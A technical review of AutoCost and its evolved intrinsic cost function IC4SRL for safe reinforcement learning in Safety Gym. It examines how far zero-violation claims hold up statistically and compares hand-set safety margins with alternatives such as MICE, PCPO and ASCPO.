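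The floor layout also helps. By default, Safety Gym places the centre of each goal at least 0.8 from the centre of any hazard, so a robot can reach every goal without going close to a hazard's edge. In a warehouse where the shelf a robot must reach is right beside a hazard, a cost for being near the hazard could keep the robot from reaching the shelf.

He et al. reply that one can always rerun AutoCost for a new learner or environment. This supports the search method but not IC4SRL, and it depends on having a simulator in which hundreds of training runs can fail harmlessly.

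### How much a measured zero proves

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* presented the tasks as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. AutoCost instead aims for zero violations after training has converged, and its robots still violate the constraints during training.

The number of violations during training can be large. Suppose the average cost starts at 5 per episode and falls steadily to zero over the first million steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, that is 1,000 episodes at an average cost of 2.5, or 2,500 in total. This total means 2,500 steps inside hazards under Safety Gym's default cost, and at least 8,300 under the graded one. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. The main text of *AutoCost* shows cost curves but gives no cost rate.

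IC4SRL might well improve that rate. Ray and colleagues point out that learners of this type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A cost that begins outside the hazard gives the learner some warning before a violation, and He and colleagues report that the robots converged quickly. Even so, reaching zero violations by the end of training is not enough to justify training a physical robot around people.

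The final zero also has a margin of error. If a policy violates the constraint in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of $N$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^N$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest violation rate that $N$ clean episodes leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For one training batch of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, the rule gives an upper bound of 10 per cent, and the exact figure is 9.5 per cent. A robot that enters a hazard in nearly one episode out of ten could still produce a batch with no violations.

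Clean batches from all five seeds would make 150 episodes and lower the bound on the average rate to 2 per cent. Adding successive batches from one run helps less, because the policy changes after every batch and the bound then applies to the average of many policies, not to the final one. A better test is to freeze the policy and run it for 3,000 episodes. If all are clean, the rate is probably below one in a thousand. This takes 3 million steps, less than a third of a training run.

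Small violations can also be too small to see on a chart. If a robot touches a pillar for one step in one episode out of fifty, the average cost per episode is 0.02. On a scale that goes up to 6, this is a third of one per cent of the height, thinner than most plotted lines. For Goal-Hazard-Point, He and colleagues also plot PPO-Lagrangian with IC4SRL on a scale that ends at about 0.12, where such a cost would be visible. The charts for the five unseen environments have only the coarse scale.

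The same formula applies to training runs. Since cost can't be negative, an average of zero over five seeds means all five runs reached zero. This result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent for new runs in that environment. Pooling the eleven successful pairings gives 55 runs and lowers the bound to about 5 per cent, if the runs share one failure rate. CPO's trouble with Doggo suggests they don't, so anyone who trains a new robot with IC4SRL should check that robot separately.

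### No sign of an independent test

No other group appears to have reproduced the IC4SRL results or used the function on another benchmark. The missing weights and code would be enough to explain this. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) could provide a much broader test, since it compares single-agent learners on 40 navigation tasks and 6 velocity tasks. IC4SRL could apply only to the navigation tasks, because the velocity tasks limit the robot's speed, which is not an input to IC4SRL's network.

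Even the group behind AutoCost seems to have moved on from the method. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a larger benchmark on Safety Gym, with robots that include drones and arms. Weiye Zhao and Changliu Liu worked on both projects. GUARD's eight algorithms include CPO and a Lagrangian method, but not AutoCost. Later work on intrinsic costs has used other baselines. For zero violations, *Controlling Underestimation Bias In Constrained Reinforcement Learning For Safe Exploration* compares against Saute and Simmer, which add safety information to the state that the agent receives.

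*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* provides some independent evidence of the problem that AutoCost was designed to solve. In its experiments, lowering the cost limit was not enough to make PPO-Lagrangian and CPO perform adequately. The experiments did not include an evolved cost function, so it is unknown whether IC4SRL would have done better.

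## Why the found cost function works, and whether a simpler one would do

He and colleagues visualized what IC4SRL had learned by placing one hazard in the middle of a grid and plotting the intrinsic cost for a robot at each position. The heatmap shows a band of cost around the hazard, so a robot incurs a cost before it reaches the hazard's edge. The search had arrived at a familiar device, the safety margin.

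The AutoCost paper also compares the picture to a neural barrier function, a learned function that control engineers use to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Training such a function requires examples already labelled safe or unsafe, whereas the search for IC4SRL used only the violations and rewards of trained robots.

The heatmap covers only a few of the network's possible inputs. It varies the robot's position around a single hazard, but the eight lidar sectors turn with the robot, so changing its heading also changes the readings. Heatmaps for several headings would show whether the network assigns a higher cost to a hazard ahead than to one behind. If it doesn't, a circular cost region with a gradual edge around the hazard could probably replace the network.

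### A limit that no policy can meet

He and colleagues then plotted the combined cost during training in Goal-Hazard-Point. Neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian ever brought it down to zero, the limit they were trying to enforce, although the extrinsic cost, which measures actual safety violations, quickly fell to zero in the same environment.

The found cost function may work because its network ends in a sigmoid, which gives every step a positive cost, even far from any hazard. AutoCost does not make this argument. Since every step has a positive cost, no policy can have a combined cost of zero. The inner problem of the search asks for the best policy among those that meet the limit, so taken literally it has no solution. The learners never satisfy the constraint, so IC4SRL keeps pushing them away from hazards.

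To see how this pressure differs from a negative cost limit, split the intrinsic cost into its lowest possible value $b$ and the remainder $m$, which depends on where the hazards are. For episodes of $T$ steps, and ignoring discounting, the constraint becomes

$$J_{c^{ex}} + J_m \le -bT$$

The constant part is equivalent to a negative limit. If $b$ were 0.001, an episode of 1,000 steps would have an effective limit of −1.0. CPO lost much of its reward at that limit when it used only the extrinsic cost. The value of $b$ is unknown, however, and could be far smaller. Unlike a negative limit alone, IC4SRL also includes $m$, which varies with position outside the hazard.

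For PPO-Lagrangian, $m$ matters because the multiplier has no effect where the cost is zero. With the extrinsic cost alone, a negative limit can raise the multiplier, but a robot outside every hazard still gets no information about which direction is safer. With IC4SRL, the multiplier keeps rising and the cost also has a slope outside the hazard. Suppose the combined cost settles at 2 per episode and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.05. Each update then adds 0.1 to the multiplier, or about 33 over 333 updates. In a much longer run, the growing multiplier could make the robot too cautious to earn reward.

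CPO's result is more puzzling. Negative limits had greatly reduced its reward by pushing it into recovery steps, which ignore reward, so a limit that is impossible to meet should have done the same here.

A likely answer is that CPO doesn't take a recovery step every time the cost is above the limit. It does so when its linear estimate predicts that no step inside the trust region can reach the limit. The largest drop in cost that this estimate can predict is

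$$\sqrt{2\delta\; g_c^{\top} H^{-1} g_c}$$

where $g_c$ is the slope of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters, $H$ measures how strongly those parameters change the policy, and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. With a limit of −1.0 and a robot that no longer enters hazards, $g_c$ is close to zero. The predicted drop is then close to zero too, and CPO falls back on recovery.

Under IC4SRL, $g_c$ stays well above zero while the robot passes near hazards. If the cost is 0.8 above the limit and the largest predicted drop is 1.0, CPO makes an ordinary update, which leaves some room for improving reward. This linear prediction is too optimistic because it ignores the sigmoid's lower bound, but the error lets CPO keep taking reward into account. The search would also have favoured cost functions with this property, because it ranked candidates by reward once enough of them had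 reached zero violations. A count of CPO's recovery steps with and without IC4SRL would test this explanation, but AutoCost does not report one.

Robots trained on IC4SRL alone, without the extrinsic cost, had far fewer violations than robots trained on the extrinsic cost alone, but neither reached zero. The band around the hazard therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. He and colleagues suggest that the intrinsic cost falls short on its own because the search only scored it in combination with the extrinsic cost. This is plausible, because a poor intrinsic cost inside the hazard would have had little effect on the score when the extrinsic cost already guided the robot out.

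### Four margins set by hand

If IC4SRL acts as a safety margin, a designer could try setting one by hand instead. He et al. tested margins of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3 times the hazard's size with PPO-Lagrangian and, in the appendix, with CPO. Only the margin of 3 reached zero violations, and agents trained with it earned much less reward than those trained with IC4SRL under both learners.

The table shows what these margins would mean for a hazard of radius 0.3, Safety Gym's default. *AutoCost* does not give the radius used in its experiments or the formula for the hand-set costs, so the table rests on the assumption that these costs have the same form as the hazard cost, which is the radius of the zone minus the distance to its centre.

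| Margin | Distance at which cost begins | Cost per step at the hazard's edge | Two zones overlap if the centres are closer than | Zero violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.75 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 | No |
| 1.75 | 0.525 | 0.225 | 1.05 | No |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.80 | Yes |

The widest margin's low reward is unsurprising. Between two hazards whose centres are 1.5 apart, a margin of 1.75 leaves a free corridor 0.45 wide, while a margin of 3 leaves none. Safety Gym can also place the centre of a goal 0.8 from the centre of a hazard, which is inside the widest zone. The robot must then incur a cost to reach some of its goals, or give them up.

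The narrower margins probably failed for the same reason as the graded extrinsic cost. A cost that fades to zero at the edge of a zone hardly discourages shallow cuts into it. A margin moves the edge outward, so a shallow cut no longer touches the hazard, but a robot that cuts in by 0.25 still gets through a margin of 1.75. Once a robot stays outside the enlarged zone, its cost is exactly zero and the multiplier stops growing. The pressure from IC4SRL never stops in this way, so the two costs differ both in shape and in whether any policy can satisfy the limit. Adding a small constant to the cost from a hand-set margin would help separate these two effects.

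He et al. take the result as evidence that the search is necessary. They argue that tuning a margin takes a lot of human effort and requires knowing each hazard's size and the robot's distance from it at every step, which they consider unrealistic. IC4SRL needs only lidar readings. They attribute its higher reward to the selection rule, which favoured high reward among the candidates with no violations.

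IC4SRL beats a margin of 3, the only safe margin tested, but this doesn't show that a 41-weight network beats a well-chosen margin, because the paper tested nothing between 1.75 and 3. The narrowest safe margin is somewhere in that gap, and it would probably earn more reward than a margin of 3. The search for IC4SRL used hundreds of training runs, while only four margins were tried. Testing margins of 2, 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75 with both learners and five seeds each would take 40 more runs, or less than four hours on the machine that ran the search. A short script could then choose the best margin by the same rule that chose IC4SRL.

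The argument about lidar is also weaker than it looks. On Safety Gym's default exponential scale, a cost that begins at a distance of 0.9 begins at a lidar reading of about 0.41. A designer could tune this threshold without measuring any distance or hazard size. The search also relied on some prior knowledge, since He and colleagues chose the hazard lidar as its input and left out the other sensors.

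Searching for a cost function is easier to justify where no single sensor reading rises steadily with danger. A network can combine several readings in ways a designer might not think of. Even in Safety Gym, it could assign a higher cost to a hazard in the robot's path than to one beside it. No one has tested whether finding such functions requires evolution or whether random search is enough.

### Building the extra cost during training

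MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation) builds its extra cost while the robot learns, so it needs no search beforehand. It comes from *Controlling Underestimation Bias In Constrained Reinforcement Learning For Safe Exploration*, a 2025 paper that attributes violations to learned estimates of future cost that are too low.

The bias arises because a learner that tries to lower cost picks the actions with the lowest estimated costs, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, and their estimates are independent, each equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.8 in three cases out of four and 1.2 in the other, so it averages 0.9. The MICE paper compared the estimates of two learners, CPO and a refined Lagrangian method, with the average cost over 1,000 episodes, and found that the estimates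 were consistently too low during training.

MICE stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and charges the robot for states that resemble them. It first compresses each state with a fixed random projection, then finds the ten stored states nearest to the current one. The intrinsic cost, before rescaling, is

$$c^{I} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

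where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, while a stored state at a distance of 0.1 adds only about 0.09. A weight in front of this cost rises when the estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. It also includes a factor that shrinks over training, so that the estimates can settle at the true cost. IC4SRL has no such mechanism, and its cost function is the same at the end of training as at the start.

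An experiment in the MICE paper replaced the remembered cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Like the constant part of IC4SRL or a negative cost limit, a fixed constant makes every state seem more costly without showing which states are dangerous. The result supports the view that an extra cost helps mainly because it varies between states.

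A simpler remedy is to train two cost estimators and use the higher estimate. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and MICE had fewer violations and higher reward in the two environments tested.

Most of the evidence for MICE is at a cost limit of 25, where "zero constraint violations" means that the cost stayed below 25. That would be a failure by AutoCost's standard. The researchers also tested limits of 0 and 15 in one environment, where a Point robot has to reach goals among hazards, and report that MICE met the constraint even at 0. IC4SRL has broader evidence at a limit of zero, where it succeeded in eleven pairings of learner and environment. The MICE paper does not cite AutoCost or compare the two methods, so there is no direct evidence on which works better.

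MICE is much easier to adopt, because its code is public and it trains one policy instead of hundreds. But its memory holds only unsafe states the robot has already visited, so the robot has to enter hazards before MICE can steer it away from them. Forgetting old states keeps the memory relevant but also removes past warnings.

### Changing the constraint instead

Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, or PCPO, leaves the environment's cost as it is and changes how the learner responds to it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a penalty that grows as the policy's expected cost approaches the limit. With $g$ for the expected cost minus the limit, the penalty for a policy safely below the limit is

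$$\varphi(g) = -\frac{\ln(-g)}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty rises. From $g = -1/\tau^2$ upwards, the penalty continues as a straight line with slope $\tau$. The appendix of the preprint by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gives a default of $\tau = 20$. The slope of the penalty, which plays the part of a Lagrange multiplier, is then 0.005 when the expected cost is 10 below the limit, 0.5 when it is 0.1 below, and 20 at the limit and beyond. PCPO also adds a small reward for informative actions near the limit.

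This early warning resembles a safety margin, which applies when a robot comes near a hazard. But PCPO's penalty applies when the average cost of a whole policy comes near its limit, even if the robot is far from any hazard at that moment.

The difference is decisive when the limit is zero. Expected cost can't be negative, so a policy can never be below the limit, and the part of the penalty that rises gradually never applies. Apart from the added reward, PCPO then becomes a fixed penalty with a weight of 20, which somebody has to guess in advance.

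Yang and colleagues did not test a limit of zero. Their main experiments used limits between 250 and 465 on robots that had to walk or run without going too fast. PCPO made learning steadier in these experiments. On the Hopper robot, with a limit of 250, its cost was 239 ± 3, compared with 259 ± 40 for a Lagrangian learner. PCPO is therefore useful against oscillation when there is room below the limit, but these results are little evidence about zero violations.

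Changliu Liu's group, which developed AutoCost, turned to constraints on the worst step of an episode. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe two such methods in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*. One, SCPO (state-wise constrained policy optimization), limits the expected value of the highest cost in an episode. The learner tracks the highest cost so far and adds up only the increases. Costs of 0, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 give increases of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the maximum of 0.2. Turning the maximum into a sum lets the researchers reuse the kind of mathematics behind CPO.

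An average can still hide rare and serious violations. ASCPO, the "absolute" version, therefore requires

$$E + kV \le w$$

where $E$ is the mean of the highest cost, $V$ is its variance, $w$ is the ceiling and $k$ sets the degree of caution. If the variance is at least $\psi$, the highest cost stays under the ceiling with a probability of at least $1 - 1/(k^2\psi + 1)$. With $\psi = 0.04$, for example, a $k$ of 10 gives 80 per cent and a $k$ of 30 gives about 97 per cent. Zhao, Li and colleagues report far better results than earlier methods on robot locomotion tasks, without needing a model of how the robot moves.

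Unlike AutoCost, ASCPO states a probability that a whole episode stays under the ceiling. But it does not make a ceiling of zero any easier to meet. If the cost is positive only inside hazards, the mean of the highest cost is zero only if the robot never enters one, which is the same requirement as before. ASCPO has more information to learn from when the cost also varies outside the hazard and the ceiling is above zero, so a designer may still need something like a margin.

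### Which route fits which robot

The choice depends first on whether violations during training do any harm, because AutoCost aims for safety only after convergence. In their 2023 survey, Zhao and colleagues say that it has no theoretical guarantee. They describe a trade-off in which methods that assume less about a robot's dynamics apply to more robots but have weaker guarantees.

For a physical robot that must not hit anything while it learns, the survey points to methods that check each action before the robot takes it. One of them, Zhao, He and Liu's own implicit safe set algorithm, runs each proposed action through a simulator for one step and, if the result would be unsafe, substitutes the nearest safe action. This requires an accurate simulator during operation and a hand-designed measure of safety. AutoCost needs a simulator only for training, but it has no mechanism to stop an unsafe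 action once the robot is operating.

If training is in simulation and the hazards have known positions or show up clearly on a sensor, a sweep of safety margins is the sensible first step, because it has one number to tune and the result is easy to interpret. A designer who can't describe the danger in advance but can recognise a violation when it happens would do better to try MICE, which also doesn't require a search. PCPO suits problems where some cost is acceptable but training keeps exceeding the limit. ASCPO fits better when a single bad step matters more than the total cost.

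AutoCost is worth its hundreds of runs mainly when a margin sweep has failed or lowers reward too much, and when many later robots will use the same cost function. The search is hard to justify for a single robot, which would take only a few runs to train.
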